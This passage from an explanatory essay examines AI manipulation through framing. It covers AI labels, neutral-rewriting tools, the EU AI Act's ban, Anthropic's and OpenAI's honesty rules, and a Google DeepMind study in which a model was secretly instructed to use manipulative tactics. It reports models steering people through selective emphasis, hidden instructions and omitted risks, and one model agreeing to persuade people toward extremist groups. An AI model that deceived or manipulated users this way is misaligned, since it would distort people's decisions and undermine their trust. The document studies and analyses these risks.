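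This is a clean test of labelling because the label was the only thing that varied. But the AI label included the word "expert", which may have reassured people who would have been suspicious of a plain "AI-generated" notice.

Labels can have other effects. People think less of a sender when they know the sender used AI for a personal message, and an AI label on the car-selling website changed which summaries led to appointments and purchases. Neither result shows that labels help readers judge an argument. Readers can learn from a label where the text came from, but not which facts are missing or whether the ones included are true.

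### Restating a text neutrally

A tool could instead remove the slant before the reader sees it. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a browser extension that does this on Twitter and news pages. It highlights passages that might trigger a cognitive bias and explains the problem. If the user clicks "Rewrite", a language model replaces the passage with a neutral version, and another click restores the original. In automatic mode, the extension hides each new post until the model has processed it, so the user doesn't see the original wording first.

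Very few experiments have tested whether such tools help readers. One is *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), which used the headlines and opening lines of ten opinion articles from the American news channel MSNBC. In the first study, OpenAI's o3-mini softened emotionally charged words but did not change the framing. In the second, it could also reframe the text for its audience. Both sets of instructions required it to keep the facts and the criticism. The paper reports that AI rewriting made people more receptive to news across party lines, but language models overestimated how well their own rewrites worked.

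However, receptiveness is an odd measure of protection. If a gentler headline makes conservatives more willing to accept MSNBC's criticism of their party, the rewrite has made the criticism more effective. That may be good for public debate, but salespeople also fit their framing to the audience.

It is also uncertain whether models can reliably undo slant. *Recognizing Is Not Reversing* (2026) had a model slant each of 60 news texts in nine ways without changing the facts. The model changed the wording, how prominently the text presented someone as responsible, or which facts came first, each at three strengths. Other models then had to detect the slant, after being warned that there might not be any, and reverse it. As the title indicates, a model that can detect slant can't necessarily reverse it.

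Neutral rewriting also has the same risks as other rewriting. Models sometimes alter a claim when told only to correct the grammar, and a reader who uses the tool in automatic mode might never compare the result with the original. Whoever chooses the tool's instructions would also gain some influence over everything its users read.

### What European law prohibits

The EU's AI Act bans certain kinds of manipulation by AI. The ban, in Article 5(1)(a), has applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later the European Commission adopted guidelines on how it interprets the Act's prohibitions, although Radel-Cormann, of the European Audiovisual Observatory, notes that they are not binding. The law firm Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that the guidelines split each ban into conditions, and that a practice is illegal only if it meets all of them. For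 manipulation, they are roughly these:

- Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service, or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, someone makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
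- That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The third condition covers effects as well as aims, so a company can break the law without meaning to manipulate anyone, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out. This matters for language models because training on users' approval can produce a misleading style that nobody intended.

The guidelines also allow "lawful persuasion". According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a system is likely to qualify if it operates transparently, facilitates free and informed consent, and complies with other relevant laws. Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

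The table applies the main conditions to three invented cases. In the first, a model makes an email about an unpaid invoice more polite. In the second, a chatbot sells a savings plan by referring to the customer's job and age. In the third, a supplement company's chatbot truthfully describes a product's benefits but omits that it is dangerous to take with blood thinners.

| Condition | Polite email | Tailored sales pitch | Health answer |
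|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | No | Perhaps, if the chatbot poses as impartial | Probably, if the company arranged the omission |
| Impairs an informed decision | No | Depends on what it hides | Yes, for people on blood thinners |
| Changes a decision | Possibly | Possibly | Probably, for some |
| Significant harm is likely | No | Only if the plan is very unsuitable | Yes |

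The polite email is clearly legal. The recipient might pay sooner because of it, but can still see what the sender wants and why.

The sales pitch is usually legal too, since mentioning a customer's age is an ordinary part of selling pensions. It would be harder to defend if the assistant presented an assigned ranking as its own judgement, as in the stock experiment by Rahman and colleagues. Even then, the likely loss would have to be serious. If the company targeted people because they were old or in debt, the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities might apply as well.

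The health answer is the most likely of the three to be illegal, although every sentence in it is true. The case would be weaker if a general chatbot had left out the warning by mistake. The patient could suffer the same harm, but it is debatable whether a random omission counts as a technique.

It could be difficult to prove that the system changed a decision. In the stock experiment, tailored framing seems to have changed the decisions of roughly 24 in every 100 people, but nobody can tell which 24. A regulator with access to a company's experiments could use such figures as evidence, but an individual customer would struggle to do so.

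Many milder cases fall under other laws. EU consumer law prohibits traders from misleading customers by leaving out important information, even if the harm isn't significant. The AI Act's ban is better understood as a rule for the worst cases than as a general standard for honest framing.

### What developers tell their models

Developers' own rules go further than the law, because they cover misleading framing even when it does no serious harm. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should think and behave, counts deliberately creating a false impression as deception, even through selective framing or technically true statements. Claude may still choose what to emphasise and put bad news kindly, as long as the result isn't misleading. The constitution also treats influencing someone in a way Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as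 a warning sign.

These honesty rules apply to what Claude sincerely asserts. Claude can still write a one-sided essay when a user asks for one, although other rules on harm apply. This exception is sensible, since lawyers and debaters need such texts, but it means the honesty rules do little to protect people who receive slanted messages that users had Claude write.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The version of 29 October 2026 is organised around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Two of them bear on framing. As Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises them, the value of honesty and transparency requires a model to be truthful about what it knows, does and is uncertain about, and the value of human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for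 themselves. The update also drops much of the detailed guidance on style.

Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* reports that an earlier version of the Model Spec prohibited models from steering users through selective emphasis. Companies building on OpenAI's models could change an assistant's communication style but could not have it pretend to be neutral while secretly pushing an agenda. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the general approach seems to have survived.

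Companies can still keep instructions about tone secret. In an example from the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), a company tells its customer service assistant to refuse refunds in empathetic language. If a customer asks, the assistant may admit that it can't give refunds, but it must not reveal the instruction to sound empathetic. The customer loses no information about the refund, so this is a fairly harmless secret. But the same version had a broader exception. Models were not to apply hidden instructions in a way that would mislead the user, unless the company had explicitly marked those instructions as confidential.

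OpenAI has made a stronger promise about its own chatbot. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), the company commits not to use system messages to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. Users can't easily check this because they can't see the messages.

Outsiders can at least test how models behave. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to persuade people to do harmful things, such as join extremist groups. The newest GPT and Claude models almost always refused, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro agreed to nearly every request. These results date from February, and newer models may behave differently. The test also covers only what a model will argue for, so a model could refuse all of these requests and still frame a mortgage misleadingly.

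### How Google DeepMind measures manipulation

Google DeepMind has published a detailed method for measuring manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influencing people's decisions by deliberately bypassing or weakening their ability to reason, whether by exploiting their biases or misrepresenting information.

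The definition leads to two measurements. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, and efficacy is how far those tactics change people's beliefs and actions. Akbulut and colleagues consider the tactics harmful even when they fail, whereas the AI Act's ban on manipulation applies only when harm is actual or likely.

The team tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements. About a third of them read one-sided information cards. The rest talked to the model, which had secret instructions to argue for one option. It also had instructions to use manipulative tactics with half of these people, and not to deceive the other half or invent misinformation for them.

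Afterwards, the researchers asked participants to act on their choice, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment. The organisations and products weren't real, but participants didn't learn this until the end.

| Topic | Both versions of the model beat the cards at | Manipulative instructions added to the effect on |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Strengthening and reversing opinions, getting people to sign petitions | Nothing detectable |
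| Finance | Strengthening and reversing choices, getting people to invest a bonus | Strengthening choices |
| Health | Nothing | Reversing choices |

Another language model measured propensity by searching the policy conversations for eight tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency, and pressure to conform. It found at least one in 30.3 percent of replies when the tested model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent when it didn't. Yet the effect on people's opinions of the policies was not detectably greater with those instructions. Counting these tactics is therefore a poor way to estimate how much a model influences people.

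Efficacy is a poor measure of manipulation too, because it includes people who changed their minds for good reasons. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this by calling it "persuasive" efficacy. The comparison with the cards also reflects every difference between a conversation and a few short texts, including the amount of information.

These tests barely measure selective emphasis. It isn't one of the eight tactics, and every participant received one-sided information, including those who only read the cards. A model that avoided threats and false promises but never mentioned a supplement's side effects could get a perfect propensity score. Results for Indian participants also differed from those for British or American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a model that passes this test in one country might not pass in another.

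Google DeepMind (2026) uses these evaluations to test its models and is looking for ethical ways to study higher-stakes conversations, such as those about deeply held personal beliefs.

### If all wording frames

One objection to rules about framing is that every description involves it. A surgeon describing an operation's risks has to mention either survival or death first, and a summary has to leave things out. If selective emphasis is forbidden, every answer breaks the rule, and whoever enforces it can punish the answers they dislike. Written examples don't necessarily help. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones in the Model Spec have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

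The reply is that the rules forbid misleading people but still allow a choice of wording. One practical test is whether a reader would probably decide differently after learning what the answer left out. A surgeon who gives the odds of survival passes, whether they say that 90 percent live or that 10 percent die, but one who talks only about walking without pain fails. Courts have long applied similar standards to advertisements, and those standards remain useful despite borderline cases.

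Models are also easier to investigate than people in one respect, because an auditor can ask the same question thousands of times. The auditor could remove the company's hidden instructions, or replace one sponsor with another, and see whether the answers stress different facts. This would quickly expose the chatbot that recommends one company's frying pan to everyone.

This reply is convincing for the supplement, because doctors largely agree on what a patient taking blood thinners needs to know. It is weaker for universal basic income, because people who disagree about the policy also disagree about which considerations matter. An audit could show that a hidden instruction had changed the answer, but not which version was balanced. Removing the instructions would also not reveal a slant that comes from the model itself, like the one in the edited political posts.
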